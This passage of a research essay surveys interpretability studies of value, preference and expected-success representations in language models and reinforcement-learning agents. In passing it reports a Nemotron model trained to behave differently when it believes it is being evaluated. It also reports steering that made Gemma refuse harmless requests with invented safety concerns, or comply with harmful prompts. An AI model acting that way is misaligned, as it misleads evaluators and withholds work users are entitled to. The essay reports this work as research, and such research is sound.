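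Ranks may understate the internal change, because words start at different points along the axis and a real increase may not lift a word from fourth place to first. The researchers also put each trained word into 20 ordinary sentences in the assistant's voice. There, the increase for the trained word was about 25 times as large as for the other 49 words. The ratio doesn't show how large the increase was, because it would be high whenever the other words hardly changed. But the model has no list to choose from in these sentences, so the increase can't come from having just chosen correctly from one. Training seems to have attached something to the word itself, at least when the assistant uses it.

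The trained word also affects unrelated work. The researchers asked 20 of the trained models to solve programming problems and to include a given word when naming things in the code. With the trained word, the solutions had fewer lines, comments and type hints, while other words made little difference. In models trained to avoid a word, using it made the code longer and more heavily commented. Steering along the value axis has the same effects. The request to use a word can't explain them, because every condition included that request.

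In one of the published examples, the problem is to find when the last ant falls off a plank. An ant walking left from position *p* falls off after *p* seconds. When the model trained to prefer "vase" used that word in its program, it wrote a short program without comments and swapped the times for the two groups of ants. With the control word "candle", it explained its reasoning in a comment and assigned the times correctly. A single pair of programs can't establish an effect on accuracy, but if the terseness reflects confidence, a word can evidently make the model confident in a wrong answer.

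### "This is good" and "I am doing well"

Two explanations fit the results on trained words. The model may represent accordions as good, or it may represent itself as doing well when it says "accordion". Jiang and colleagues distinguish them using a second direction from the same game, called the boundary axis. They derive it by comparing the paragraph in which the player first satisfies the rule with the next one. Both paragraphs satisfy the rule, but only the second comes after the user has approved the player's guess.

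In ten of the trained models, the researchers measured both axes on the trained word in the user's list and on the same word in the assistant's answer. They also took the model from before preference training, steered its activations on one word in the user's list, and counted how often the model picked that word.

| | Trained word ranks highest in the user's list | Trained word ranks highest in the assistant's answer | Effect of positive steering on the word in the user's list |
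|---|---|---|---|
| Value axis | 19.3% → 20.2% | 24.1% → 35.9% | No increase in how often the model picks it |
| Boundary axis | Increases | Increases | Picked 37.7% → 44.1% of the time |

If the model represents accordions as good, this should be visible while it reads the list, because it has to favour an option before it can pick it. An estimate of how well the assistant is doing should appear only once the assistant has started to answer, because before then there is nothing to assess. The boundary axis behaves like the first kind of representation and the value axis like the second. The steering results are consistent with this, since pushing along the boundary axis makes an option more attractive to the model, while pushing along the value axis in either direction makes the model pick that option less often.

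Both axes were built from paragraphs in the assistant's voice, so a difference in speaker can't by itself explain why the value axis is inactive in the user's list. Other reasons for caution are that the boundary axis comes from layer 19 and the value axis from layer 21, and that the steering effect is a gain of 6.4 percentage points over ten words in one model. The steered model also had not yet learned to prefer anything, so the steering result doesn't show that the trained models use the boundary axis to choose their word.

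"Good" may also be the wrong name for what the boundary axis measures. Jiang and colleagues describe it as a generic notion of how good something is, meaning how likely it is to earn the user's approval. But a waiter may know which dish will please a customer without liking the dish himself. The axis also contrasts text written before the first "+1" with text written after it, so it may partly reflect whether praise has already been given.

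Even so, this comparison counts against expected success explaining everything. Preference training changed the response to the trained word on both axes, but only the boundary axis influenced which option the model picked. In this respect, the boundary axis is more like the preference vector of Gilg and colleagues than like the value axis.

### Prompts, benchmarks and evaluations

If the axis measures expected success, activity along it should depend on what the model is good at. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on worked answers from GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, and separately on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Activity along the axis then increased on correct answers to new questions from the benchmark used in training, but not on answers from MATH-500, a harder set of mathematics problems. A general boost to anything the model treats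 as good would have increased activity on both. But the effect was very narrow, since even training on mathematics did not carry over to other mathematics problems. The model had also learned to imitate the benchmark's style of answer, so the increase may partly reflect familiarity with that style.

They also measured the axis on 57,432 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, just before the model would begin its reply. Narrow requests, such as extracting a number from a passage and returning it in a fixed format, had the highest values. Extraction tasks made up 33 percent of the top quarter of prompts and none of the bottom quarter. The lowest-scoring prompts included politically sensitive questions, such as "is Taiwan China?", but also a request for a one-paragraph synopsis of *Swan Lake*.

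There is nothing bad about *Swan Lake*, and Qwen should be able to summarise it. But for both the synopsis and the question about Taiwan, it is hard to say what would count as a fully successful answer. This fits the view that the direction measures expected success better than the view that it measures good and bad. The pattern is nearly absent in the model before post-training (the stages that follow pretraining), which Jiang and colleagues take as evidence that post-training produced it. But they scored that earlier model with an axis taken from the post-trained model. The earlier model may have its own estimate of success along a slightly different direction, which this test would miss.

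The last case concerns a model that behaves differently when it believes someone is testing it. Tim Hua and colleagues fine-tuned a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model on made-up documents describing "Wood Labs" as a company that evaluates AI systems. They then trained it to write type hints during evaluations but not in ordinary use. Jiang and colleagues used the same game to build a new value axis for Nemotron, and the axis reached an AUROC of about 0.8 on held-out rules. They gave the model programming questions that included either a mention of Wood Labs or a sign of ordinary deployment.

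The axis did not distinguish the two kinds of prompt before the special training, but afterwards the Wood Labs prompts scored higher, with a Cohen's d of about 0.7. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model may associate evaluation with expected reward, or that evaluations may have a clearer standard of success, which is using type hints. The second explanation would also explain why extraction tasks score well on Chatbot Arena. Testing a model trained to write type hints in ordinary use and omit them in evaluations would help decide between the two, because deployment would then have the clear standard.

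### Value neurons and prediction errors

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for expected success in individual neurons. They trained a small network, the value probe, to predict from a model's activations whether its answer to a question would be correct. The probe makes a prediction V at every token and learns by reducing two kinds of error:

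$$\delta_t = \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) \;\text{ before the end}, \qquad \delta_T = r - V(s_T) \;\text{ at the end}$$

Here, s is the text so far, r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and γ is a number just below 1. Each prediction should match the next one, and the last should match the outcome. This is temporal-difference learning, a standard way to learn values in reinforcement learning.

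They then tested the probe on the question alone, before the model had written anything. It still predicted success after they removed all but the most heavily weighted 1 percent of its inputs. They call the remaining neurons value neurons. The result held for several sizes of Qwen model, for Llama, Gemma and Phi models, and for five sets of mathematics and science questions. Much the same neurons turned up for different question sets. Those found with GSM8K and with ARC had at least three-quarters of their neurons in common (the number of shared neurons divided by the number in either set was above 0.6). Two models that had received different reinforcement learning from the same starting point also shared more value neurons than chance would predict, so these neurons probably predate the reinforcement learning.

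The most striking result came from switching off value neurons. Xu and colleagues set the top 1 percent in a single layer to zero in a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that normally solved 75.2 percent of MATH500 problems. Accuracy fell to 20.3 percent on average across the four layers they tried, and to 1.2 percent in one of them. When they switched off a random 1 percent instead, accuracy was 74.6 percent.

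This shows that the neurons matter a great deal, but not that they matter because they represent value. A model that had lost only its estimate of how well it was doing might persist with bad approaches or abandon good ones, but it should still get some easy problems right. An accuracy of 1.2 percent suggests more general damage. Many computations may rely on the chosen neurons, and a random 1 percent would usually miss neurons like that. Such neurons would also turn up across datasets and related models.

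Xu and colleagues' second probe adds to this doubt. It learned only from the final outcome and was not required to make successive predictions match. Switching off the neurons it relied on reduced accuracy much less, to 66.4 percent. They correctly conclude that temporal-difference learning finds neurons more critical to reasoning. But if the damage came from losing the model's estimate of success, we would expect switching off neurons chosen for predicting success to do comparable harm. A better test would compare value neurons with equally active neurons unrelated to success.

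The main experiments also use early layers, from the second to the fifth, whereas in the work on Qwen3-8B the value axis emerged only after layer 13. A signal in layer 2, before the model has begun its answer, may reflect little more than features of the question that make it hard. Such a signal would help predict success, but it would describe the question.

Xu and colleagues also report "dopamine neurons", named after the brain cells that respond when a reward is larger or smaller than expected. Their main example is neuron 1517 in layer 5 of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. On a problem that the probe predicted the model would fail, the neuron's activity spiked when the model reached a key step, at around the 300th token, and again near the final answer. On a problem that the probe predicted it would solve, the activity dropped when the model made a mistake. When the researchers switched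 off the top 20 percent of value neurons in earlier layers, this pattern broke down, whereas switching off a random 20 percent had little effect.

These examples are intriguing, but the method for finding the neurons is weak. Xu and colleagues score each neuron by adding the typical height of its peak during unexpected successes to the typical depth of its trough during unexpected failures. A neuron whose activity always swings widely would score well, because the method doesn't compare its peaks in successes with its peaks in failures. The evidence that the swings coincide with real surprises comes mainly from plots of individual cases, and they leave quantitative measures to future work.

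### How much of the maze study this explains

Han and colleagues concluded that their axis tracks more than confidence, but they measured confidence by the model's probability of answering "True" when asked if it was correct. That probability may be a poor guide to the model's internal estimate of whether it was correct. When Xu and colleagues compared ways of predicting accuracy on MATH500, the confidence the model stated in words had a correlation of only 0.08 with accuracy, against 0.47 for value neurons and 0.46 for an older method that uses the whole activation. These figures don't carry over directly, because Xu and colleagues used another model and made the prediction before it answered. But answers with the same stated confidence could easily differ in the model's internal estimate of how likely they are to be right, and an axis that tracked this estimate would still separate right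 answers from wrong ones, as Han and colleagues found.

The maze vectors also come from the moment when the model commits to a move, which is when a measure of the assistant's own progress should be active. This may explain why Han found no clear sign that models like the rewarded emoji outside the game. Measuring the axis on the ruler while the model is still reading its surroundings would repeat, in the maze, the comparison between the user's list and the assistant's answer. If rulers have become good to the model, activity should already be higher at that point. If only the step onto a ruler counts as success, activity should rise when the model answers.

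This view explains refusals and gloomy answers about the model's own state less well. A model that expects to fail may decline to try, and human text often links failure with low spirits, but neither reaction follows from an estimate of success alone. To test the two views, researchers could train a model to prefer "accordion" and then ask it to write about music without using that word. An accidental "accordion" should lower activity along the axis if the axis measures expected success at the present task, but raise it if training has made the model represent the word as good in general.

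## The view that models hold one general measure of preference

A language model choosing between a competition mathematics problem and a scene for a romantic comedy will usually make the same choice each time. On the third view, it represents how favourable each option is on a single internal measure and picks the option with the higher value. Reward training would make rulers attractive by raising their value on this measure, which also applies to mathematics problems and anything else the model might choose. The boundary axis, which influenced the word a model picked from a list, may reflect such a measure.

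### From choices to a score for each task

Gilg and colleagues gave two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, pairs of tasks and told them to choose one and complete it. The pool of 6,000 tasks included real requests to ChatGPT, short instructions, competition mathematics, harmful requests and requests that set one value against another. To turn the choices into a score for each task, called its utility, they used a method that Mazeika and colleagues had applied to language models in *Utility Engineering* (2025). It assumes that the chance of choosing task i over task j depends only on the difference between their utilities:

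$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \Phi(\mu_i - \mu_j)$$

μ is a task's utility and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a utility difference of 0 into a probability of 50 percent and a difference of 1 into 84 percent. The fitting procedure finds the utilities that make the observed choices most likely. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reports earlier experiments in which about 15 comparisons per task were enough for stable results, and utilities from repeated runs correlated at 0.94 with the originals.

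Adding 10 to every utility wouldn't change any of the predicted choices. The scale therefore has no natural zero, so it can't show whether a model regards its least favourite task as bad or just less good than the others.

*Utility Engineering* found that a single set of utilities predicts the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. To look for such a measure inside the models, Gilg and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from activations. They recorded the activations at the end of a message that contained only one task. The model had no other task to compare it with, so the probe must be detecting something about the task itself.

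On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.867 in Gemma and 0.943 in Qwen. When the researchers left a whole topic, such as mathematics, out of the training data and tested the probe on it, the correlations fell only to 0.834 and 0.872. For comparison, they trained a probe on the output of a text encoder, a model that turns a text into numbers summarising its content. This probe did worse in both tests, and the gap was wider on unseen topics. A description of the task therefore explains only part of the models' preferences.

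The probe also separated true statements from false ones, although it was trained only on choices between tasks. Cohen's d was about 1.9 in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen.

None of this shows that reward produced the preferences. The earlier experiments come closer to showing it, because the researchers also trained a probe on the version of Gemma from before post-training to predict the finished model's preferences. Its correlation on unseen topics was 0.63, against 0.82 for a probe trained on the finished model. The difference was largest for harmful requests, security, sensitive creative writing, mathematics and coding, all of which developers focus on in post-training. Post-training seems to make the preferences it instils easier to detect with a probe that works across topics. But the researchers trained a separate probe for each model, so the comparison can't show whether training attached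 these topics to a direction that already existed.

### Steering a choice

To test whether the preference vector affects choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to Gemma's activations on the words of one task and subtracted it on the words of another. The model chose the first task about 1 percent of the time at the strongest negative setting and about 99 percent of the time at the strongest positive setting. The change was only 6 percent of the typical size of the activations, and a random direction of the same size had no effect. The researchers set the 6 percent limit after seeing the results, but an effect this large doesn't depend on the exact limit.

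In the earlier experiments, steering shifted choices by only about 17 percentage points, even though the model was already undecided on the pairs tested. The steering vector came from a probe at layer 31. The later work found that steering is effective mainly between layers 17 and 26, which may explain much of the difference.

Another experiment suggests that, after those layers, Gemma may store the result of its evaluation as a decision about which task to do. The researchers presented the same two tasks in both orders and copied the activations at the end of one prompt into the other. This reversed the model's choice in about 84 percent of cases. When the receiving prompt contained two unrelated tasks, the copied activations still changed the choice in about 31 percent of cases, apparently because they carried an instruction such as "pick the second option". The copying worked best between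 layers 28 and 34.

Williams considers the steering results the strongest evidence so far for something like a common currency that guides a model's decisions as it makes them. But even a strong preference need not involve valence. He points out that a person with an addiction may want something badly, get it and feel little pleasure.

### Favoured by whom?

A model's preferences change with the character it plays, so Gilg and colleagues tested whether the probe's scores change too. Telling a model "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese" shifted both its choices and the scores of tasks about cheese, and the two shifts correlated at about 0.95. The scores also followed the choices when a prompt combined a love of cheese with a dislike of mathematics and the task was a mathematics problem about cheese. The researchers then changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography so that the character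 either loved or hated a particular subject. In 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma, the score of the task about that subject rose more than any of the other 49 scores.

One test used a character who enjoys cruelty and finds constructive tasks disgusting. The researchers paired 500 harmful requests with benign requests on the same topics and placed a finished answer to each in the model's turn. They subtracted the average score for the benign cases from the average for the harmful ones.

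| | Default assistant | Evil character |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Probe on the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The difference changed sign in Gemma but not in the text encoder, so Gemma seems to represent what the evil character favours along the same direction as what the assistant favours. An introspective character called Aura, whose prompt does not reverse the assistant's values, reduced the difference without changing its sign.

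However, the researchers take this measurement after the harmful answer is complete. A high score might mean that the evil character has just done well by its own standards, which is closer to the expected-success view. At the end of the user's message, before any answer, the difference between harmful and benign requests shrank but did not change sign, and in Qwen it did not change sign at either point. The results for true and false statements are harder to explain in terms of success. When Gemma played a compulsive liar, false statements scored higher than true ones even at the end of the user's message, and Cohen's d went from +1.9 to −1.84.

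The researchers also used the assistant's probe to predict the evil character's choices among ordinary tasks. The two characters' utilities correlate at −0.146, so if the probe had learned only the assistant's preferences, its predictions should correlate with the evil character's utilities at about that level. Instead, they correlated at +0.243. A fixed list of good and bad tasks can't explain this result, but the correlation is weak, accounting for about 6 percent of the variation in the utilities. The result may also depend on details of the method, because the earlier experiments found a correlation of −0.16 for a character with the same name and a very similar description.

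The result is more convincing because it fits a wider pattern. Gilg and colleagues tested seven characters, including a mathematician, a slacker and a contrarian, and used each one's probe to predict the choices of the other six. In all 42 cases, the probe did better than the similarity between the two characters' preferences would suggest. But its predictions usually resembled the preferences of the character it was trained on more than those of the character being tested. The characters' representations of preference are therefore partly shared and partly specific to each character.

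These results suggest that the direction encodes whether the current character favours something, rather than a fixed kind of goodness. Steering in open conversation suggests the same. Pushing Gemma in the positive direction made the evil character more evil, but the default assistant's rating for evil stayed at the bottom of the scale.

If reward training works through this direction, it may teach the model to represent rulers as good only for the character that earned the reward. A model trained as the default assistant might then avoid rulers when it plays a contrarian. Williams also asks whether such preferences belong to the model at all, since an actor can track what a character wants without wanting it. Some philosophers reply that the character itself has the preferences. On both accounts, a change of character could change what the model pursues.

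### Preference or obedience to the prompt?

Another explanation is that the vector tracks how well an option complies with the prompt. An evil prompt calls for harmful tasks, so harmful tasks would score higher even if the model had no preference.

Gilg and colleagues reply that steering can make a character act against its prompt. When they added the vector to the words of a benign task, the evil character chose that task over a harmful one. If the vector represented obedience to the prompt, it should have pushed the character towards the harmful task wherever they applied it. Steering also worked when the character was described in an earlier message. The default assistant, which has no character prompt to obey, also responded strongly. With negative steering it refused harmless requests and invented safety concerns, and with strong positive steering it turned down some work as beneath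 it.

This is a good reply to the simple version of the objection, though the researchers acknowledge that other explanations are possible, such as how prominent a task is in the model's processing. Prominence alone can't explain the cheese results, because "you hate cheese" draws as much attention to cheese as "you adore cheese" but has the opposite effect on the score.

The direction must reflect preferences among ordinary tasks, not only whether the model would refuse a task. When the researchers left out the main set of harmful requests and refitted everything, the new direction had a cosine of 0.96 with the original. Leaving out a set of ordinary short instructions changed it much more, to a cosine of 0.71. Refusal may still play a part, since positive steering raised Gemma's compliance with harmful prompts from 0 to 65 percent.

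### Does the model depend on this direction?

Removing the direction from Gemma left at least 98 percent of its choices unchanged, although on this view the model should have become close to indifferent. Removing a random direction changed more choices, leaving between 75 and 96 percent the same. Other directions may carry the same information, or the model may usually choose in some other way.

Gilg and colleagues found some evidence of such backups. They removed the vector from the activations, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this several times. On familiar topics, the new probes worked almost as well as the first. On unseen topics, their accuracy fell sharply after the first removal, which suggests that most of them relied on details of particular topics. But the second direction predicted the preferences of different characters about as well as the first, with median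 correlations of 0.55 and 0.58. The general part of preference therefore seems to occupy at least two dimensions, so describing it as one measure is too simple, even for Gemma.

The results for Qwen fit this view less well. Its utilities were easier to predict than Gemma's, but steering at the best layer changed the probability of choosing a task by only 0.06, against 0.94 in Gemma, and much stronger steering did not help. This was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, and Qwen's mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network, may need other steering methods. So far, the evidence that a preference vector controls choice comes only from Gemma.

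Gilg and colleagues also trained a sadistic character into Qwen's weights, using example conversations. The original assistant's probe predicted the sadistic model's preferences at −0.10, and the sadistic model's probe predicted the assistant's at +0.05, though each worked well on the model it came from. Reward training also changes the weights, so if such a change can create strong preferences that the original probe's direction doesn't capture, reward training need not attach what it rewards to an existing general measure.

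The change in the weights or the choice of model could explain this failure. Other researchers had trained 11 characters into the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, and for all 11, an assistant's probe beat the comparison based on similar preferences. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the larger model may keep its characters' preferences further apart. Training the same sadist into Gemma, where steering works, would help separate these explanations.

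### What is good and what is true

The preference vector's response to true statements suggests that it may represent something broader than preference. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, found a similar overlap using a different method. They asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported or opposed 134 statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", chosen so that support and opposition were roughly balanced. They recorded the model's activations just before it answered, then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which those activations varied most.

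At layer 28, this direction accounted for 26.3 percent of the variation and correlated at 0.892 with the model's answers. Lu and colleagues call it the Valence-Assent Axis, because they think it represents both what is good and what the model accepts as true. It is prominent partly because the method uses a balanced set of yes-or-no questions, in which the answer the model is about to give is likely to be one of the main differences between cases.

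Steering gives better evidence that the axis is general. Pushing along it made the model judge news headlines as more positive. It also affected choices between words such as "gain" and "loss" in a prompt with no other content, but had no detectable effect on neutral pairs such as "apple" and "banana". The researchers varied the order of the words, so a tendency to pick the first option can't explain this. Steering had significant effects on headlines and on opinions in all eight models they tested.

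The axis also affects factual reasoning. After steering, a model asked whether "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet might claim that "i" comes before "h". Asked whether toads are frogs, the model emphasised their differences when steered towards "no" and their classification when steered towards "yes". In one published example, steering changed Qwen2.5-14B's answer but not its reasoning. The model correctly reasoned that "house" comes before "ice" but still answered that the opposite statement was right.

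To compare good with true, Lu and colleagues found a separate truth axis from statements about the order of letters. They measured the activations for these statements along both axes, and the two sets of measurements correlated at 0.995. This looks as though the axes are nearly identical, but such a correlation can be high for quite different directions. Take the toy vectors for rulers and sums, (3, 4, 0) and (3, 0, 4), whose cosine is 0.36. Suppose that true statements sit at the first vector and false ones at its negative. Their positions along the first direction are +5 and −5, and along the second they are

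$$\pm\frac{3\cdot 3 + 4\cdot 0 + 0\cdot 4}{5} = \pm 1.8$$

The two sets of positions correlate perfectly because both directions separate true from false, so the similarity between the axes themselves is more informative. It was 0.64 in Qwen2.5-14B and ranged from 0.38 to 0.80 across the eight models. For an axis based on pleasant and unpleasant words, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.68. Judgements of good and true therefore share a substantial component, but each also has a large separate component.

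The shared component looks more like endorsement than valence. In five of the eight models, the original axis was closer to the truth axis than to the word-based one, which would be odd if it mainly represented pleasantness. In seven of the eight, it also predicted the model's own answers about letters better than it predicted the correct answers. Lu and colleagues describe it as a control signal for assent, and expect it to have little effect on a direct calculation such as 3 + 8, where the model has nothing to accept or reject. The word pairs are the main evidence for something beyond assent, since the prompt contains no claim. But some of the pairs are words such as "true" and "false" or "support" and "oppose", and the published result combines these with pairs such as "happy" and "sad".

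Models can also mix up different kinds of approval without holding a single measure of it. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) compared how people and models rated sentences for morality and grammar. People's two sets of ratings were almost unrelated (r = 0.05), but those of Qwen2.5-7B correlated at 0.46. The model gave a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children −3.77 for grammar, on a scale from −10 to 10. Bad grammar, however, hardly affected its moral ratings. If the model judged both on one scale of approval, we would expect bad grammar to make an act seem worse too. Cho and colleagues found this confusion mainly in models with public weights, and could repair it by reversing activity along the moral direction.

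Endorsement would also explain why Gilg and colleagues' preference vector separates true from false. The default assistant favours true statements and a compulsive liar favours false ones, which fits the reversal in Gemma. If so, something that scores high on such a measure after reward training may be something the current character would endorse, whether or not the model represents it as pleasant.

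## The view that learned goals stay tied to their targets

A network can learn to pursue something without any general measure of welfare, success or preference. A network rewarded for going to cheese will learn to do so reliably, but nothing in the process requires it to represent the reward or to represent cheese as good. The fourth view holds that reward training generally works like this, and that a goal learned from one reward has little in common with a goal learned from another.

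### What reward strengthens

Turner argues in "Reward is not the optimization target" that a trained network will not usually come to value the reward signal above everything else. He also argues that reward only strengthens some of the network's computations and weakens others, and does not indicate to the network how good an outcome is.

He gives the example of someone who goes out for pizza with friends. The reward from the first bite mostly strengthens thoughts about friends, food and the way to the shop. If the person had gone because pizza would be so rewarding, the reward would have strengthened that thought instead, and the person would have become a little more interested in reward itself.

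One objection is that training selects for networks that earn a lot of reward, so it should produce networks that seek reward. Turner replies that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the goal is the only red object in a maze, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects.

This is a good reply, but by the same reasoning the rewards can't favour a network that simply goes to cheese over one that represents cheese as good. The outcome depends on which is easier to learn from the network's starting point.

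In 2022, Turner argued that a network was unlikely to make reward its main goal because it would know nothing about reward early in training. By 2025, he had given up this argument for language models, which have already read about reward. They have also read about good and bad, so they could have a general sense of good before reward training begins. Agents trained from scratch are a useful comparison because they never see human text, so any general sense of good they have must come from reward training.

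### Shard theory

Turner and Quintin Pope developed these ideas into shard theory, an account of how people and machines acquire values. Udell and Noosphere89 define a shard as a computation that steers behaviour in particular contexts. When a shard leads to a reward, it becomes more likely to activate in similar contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of a person whose reward system activates when a friend smiles. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke.

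A network with several shards that favour different actions doesn't need a shared measure of how good their targets are, because the shards can compete through the scores for its possible moves. Suppose a cheese shard adds 2 to the score for "left" and a corner shard adds 1.5 to the score for "up". The network will probably go left. If the cheese is further away and its shard adds only 1, the network will probably go up. The network does this without computing a value for the cheese or the corner, although an observer could describe it as weighing one value against the other.

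### Cheese or corner

The main evidence comes from the maze-solving network that Mini and colleagues studied. Langosco, Koch and colleagues had trained it to find cheese for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The network has 3.5 million parameters, takes a small image of the whole maze as input and has no memory of earlier steps. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5×5 squares, so a goal of reaching the cheese and a goal of reaching the top right would both have earned the reward.

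When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it, sometimes heads for the corner, and in a few mazes reaches neither. Mini and colleagues looked at about 5,200 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner split at a point they call the decision square. Three distances predicted with 82.4 percent accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing that it would. One was the distance from the cheese to the corner. The other two were the distance from the cheese to the decision square, measured in steps and in a straight line.

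Straight-line distance helps predict the network's choices, even though only the number of steps affects how soon the reward arrives. A network that chose by expected reward should ignore straight-line distance, so this is evidence against the expected-success view. The evidence is weak, because leaving out the distance reduces accuracy only to 81.7 percent.

The distance from the cheese to the corner matters much more, since accuracy falls to 75.9 percent without it. In one maze described by Mini and colleagues, the network detours four squares to reach cheese near the corner. In another, it passes up cheese that is only two squares out of its way but further from the corner. If cheese were simply good to the network, the shorter detour should be more attractive. The pattern makes more sense if cheese attracts the network mainly in situations like those where it earned the reward.

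### Redirecting the network

Mini and colleagues found the eleven cheese-tracking channels by looking through the 128 channels in a middle layer. To test them, they replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. This changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly affect behaviour through the location of the cheese, though they also carry some other information.

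The researchers then redirected the network by setting one activation in channel 55 to a high value. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and calculated how strongly the network favoured the path to the chosen square:

$$P = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

Here t is the number of steps in the shortest path and π is the probability that the network takes the correct step at each square, so P is a kind of average probability per step. Across all squares of 13×13 mazes, P averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels.

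These figures are not success rates. A network that took the correct step with probability 0.647 at each of ten squares would complete the path without a wrong turn only

$$0.647^{10} \approx 0.013$$

or 1.3 percent of the time, though it might recover from its mistakes. The edits worked less well for squares far from the usual route to the top right. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways that the researchers did not find.

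They also made a cheese vector by subtracting the network's activations in a maze without cheese from those in the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector while the network ran made the network much less likely to go to the cheese, and in most mazes it had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding the vector had no effect. The vector also worked in other mazes, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, so it does not represent cheese in general, let alone goodness.

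Turner made a second vector by comparing a maze with a copy in which the path reached further towards the top-right corner. Adding this vector drew the network towards the corner, often in other mazes too, while subtracting it had little effect. He also tried the cheese vector on the other maze networks from Langosco and colleagues, which differed in where the cheese could appear during training. The vector worked in nearly all the networks that ever made a detour to reach cheese.

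Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects at once. This combination gives some evidence about whether the two goals depend on a shared component. In the earlier toy example, the vectors for two rewarded tasks were (3, 4, 0) and (3, 0, 4), with the first coordinate standing for "good". Adding one and subtracting the other gives

$$(3, 0, 4) - (3, 4, 0) = (0, -4, 4)$$

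so the shared coordinate cancels out. If both goals worked mainly through such a coordinate, the combined edit should have had little effect. It was effective in the maze network, which suggests that the parts specific to each target do most of the work. This assumes that any shared component is about equally large in both vectors.

### Does the network want the cheese or only see it?

A commenter on the original post by Mini and colleagues asked why channel 55 counts as part of the network's motivation, since it may only encode a belief about where the cheese is. Another suggested that the top-right vector makes the network see a path to the corner. The researchers answered that motivation must ultimately consist of simple operations, and that changing the encoded location of the cheese changes where the network goes.

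That is a reasonable way to use the word "motivation", but a network with a general sense of good would also have to track the cheese to reach it. Editing channel 55 changes the location that later layers receive, and those layers could treat it as "the cheese is here" or as "something good is here". *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) makes the related point that systems can head for cheese using very different internal mechanisms. The maze experiments therefore show that information about a particular target steers the network, but they don't rule out a generic valence signal in the later layers.

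### The critic's single number

There was a generic signal in training, because Langosco and colleagues used an actor-critic method. The actor assigns a probability to each possible action. The critic outputs a single number, V, which estimates the future reward from the present state. The algorithm uses this estimate to calculate each action's advantage:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Q is the expected future reward after taking action a in state s. If Q is 8 and the critic's estimate is 6, the advantage is the difference, 2, and training makes the action more likely. An estimate of 9 would instead give an advantage of −1, and training would make the action less likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the critic as "a learned measuring instrument" and not a second agent.

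The critic uses the same scale for everything that earns a reward, but the actor does not need the critic's output to choose its actions. A developer could delete that output after training without changing the agent's behavior. In some agents, the actor and critic share most of their layers, so the actor could use information about value, but the shared layers don't show that it does.

In one experiment, the actor and critic learned different goals. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. The actor learned to move right, while the critic learned to associate reward with a location. If the actor had just followed the critic's estimate, we would expect both to learn the same goal.

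In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) trained agents on video games and compared separate actor and critic layers with layers that the two share. The critic's separate layers contained 41 percent more information about value than the shared layers, and the actor's contained 37 percent more. The actor's layers were also 23 percent better for identifying which action the agent had just taken, while the critic's were 48 percent worse.

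An actor can therefore carry a good deal of information about value even when it shares no layers with a critic. This counts somewhat against a strict version of the fourth view, but positions nearer the cheese are worth more, so an actor that tracks its distance from the cheese will automatically carry information about value. The comparison also measures only what information is present, not whether the actor uses it.

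The critic's value estimate need not correspond to a general sense of good either. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained an agent on Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent receives a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, and gains or loses 0.1 when its health changes. The researchers changed one or two details of a game state at a time and recorded how the critic's estimate changed.

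The agent can collect a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe. In 95.61 percent of the states tested, the critic's estimate was higher with both the diamond and the pickaxe present than with only one or neither. Ranking the four versions at random would give this result 25 percent of the time. In 82.25 percent of the states tested, the critic also gave nearby water the highest value when the agent was thirsty and in poor health.

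When Naderi and colleagues gave the agent the tools and materials of a late-game player, the critic's estimate of future reward fell in 89.1 percent of the comparisons, because the achievements tied to those items could no longer bring a reward. After the agent had achieved almost everything, the estimate was close to zero. A measure of how well things were going would presumably be high then. So even a critic, which reward training shapes directly, doesn't have to learn the kind of signal that Han and colleagues describe.

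### Plans, keys and crosses

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found representations of specific plans in an agent trained from scratch to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. For each square of the board, linear probes could predict from the agent's activations whether the agent would later step onto that square and from which direction. Other probes made similar predictions about pushing boxes.

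The researchers then edited these representations in levels with a short route and a long one. They added the "never" vector to squares on the short route and the appropriate direction vector to the first square of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route.

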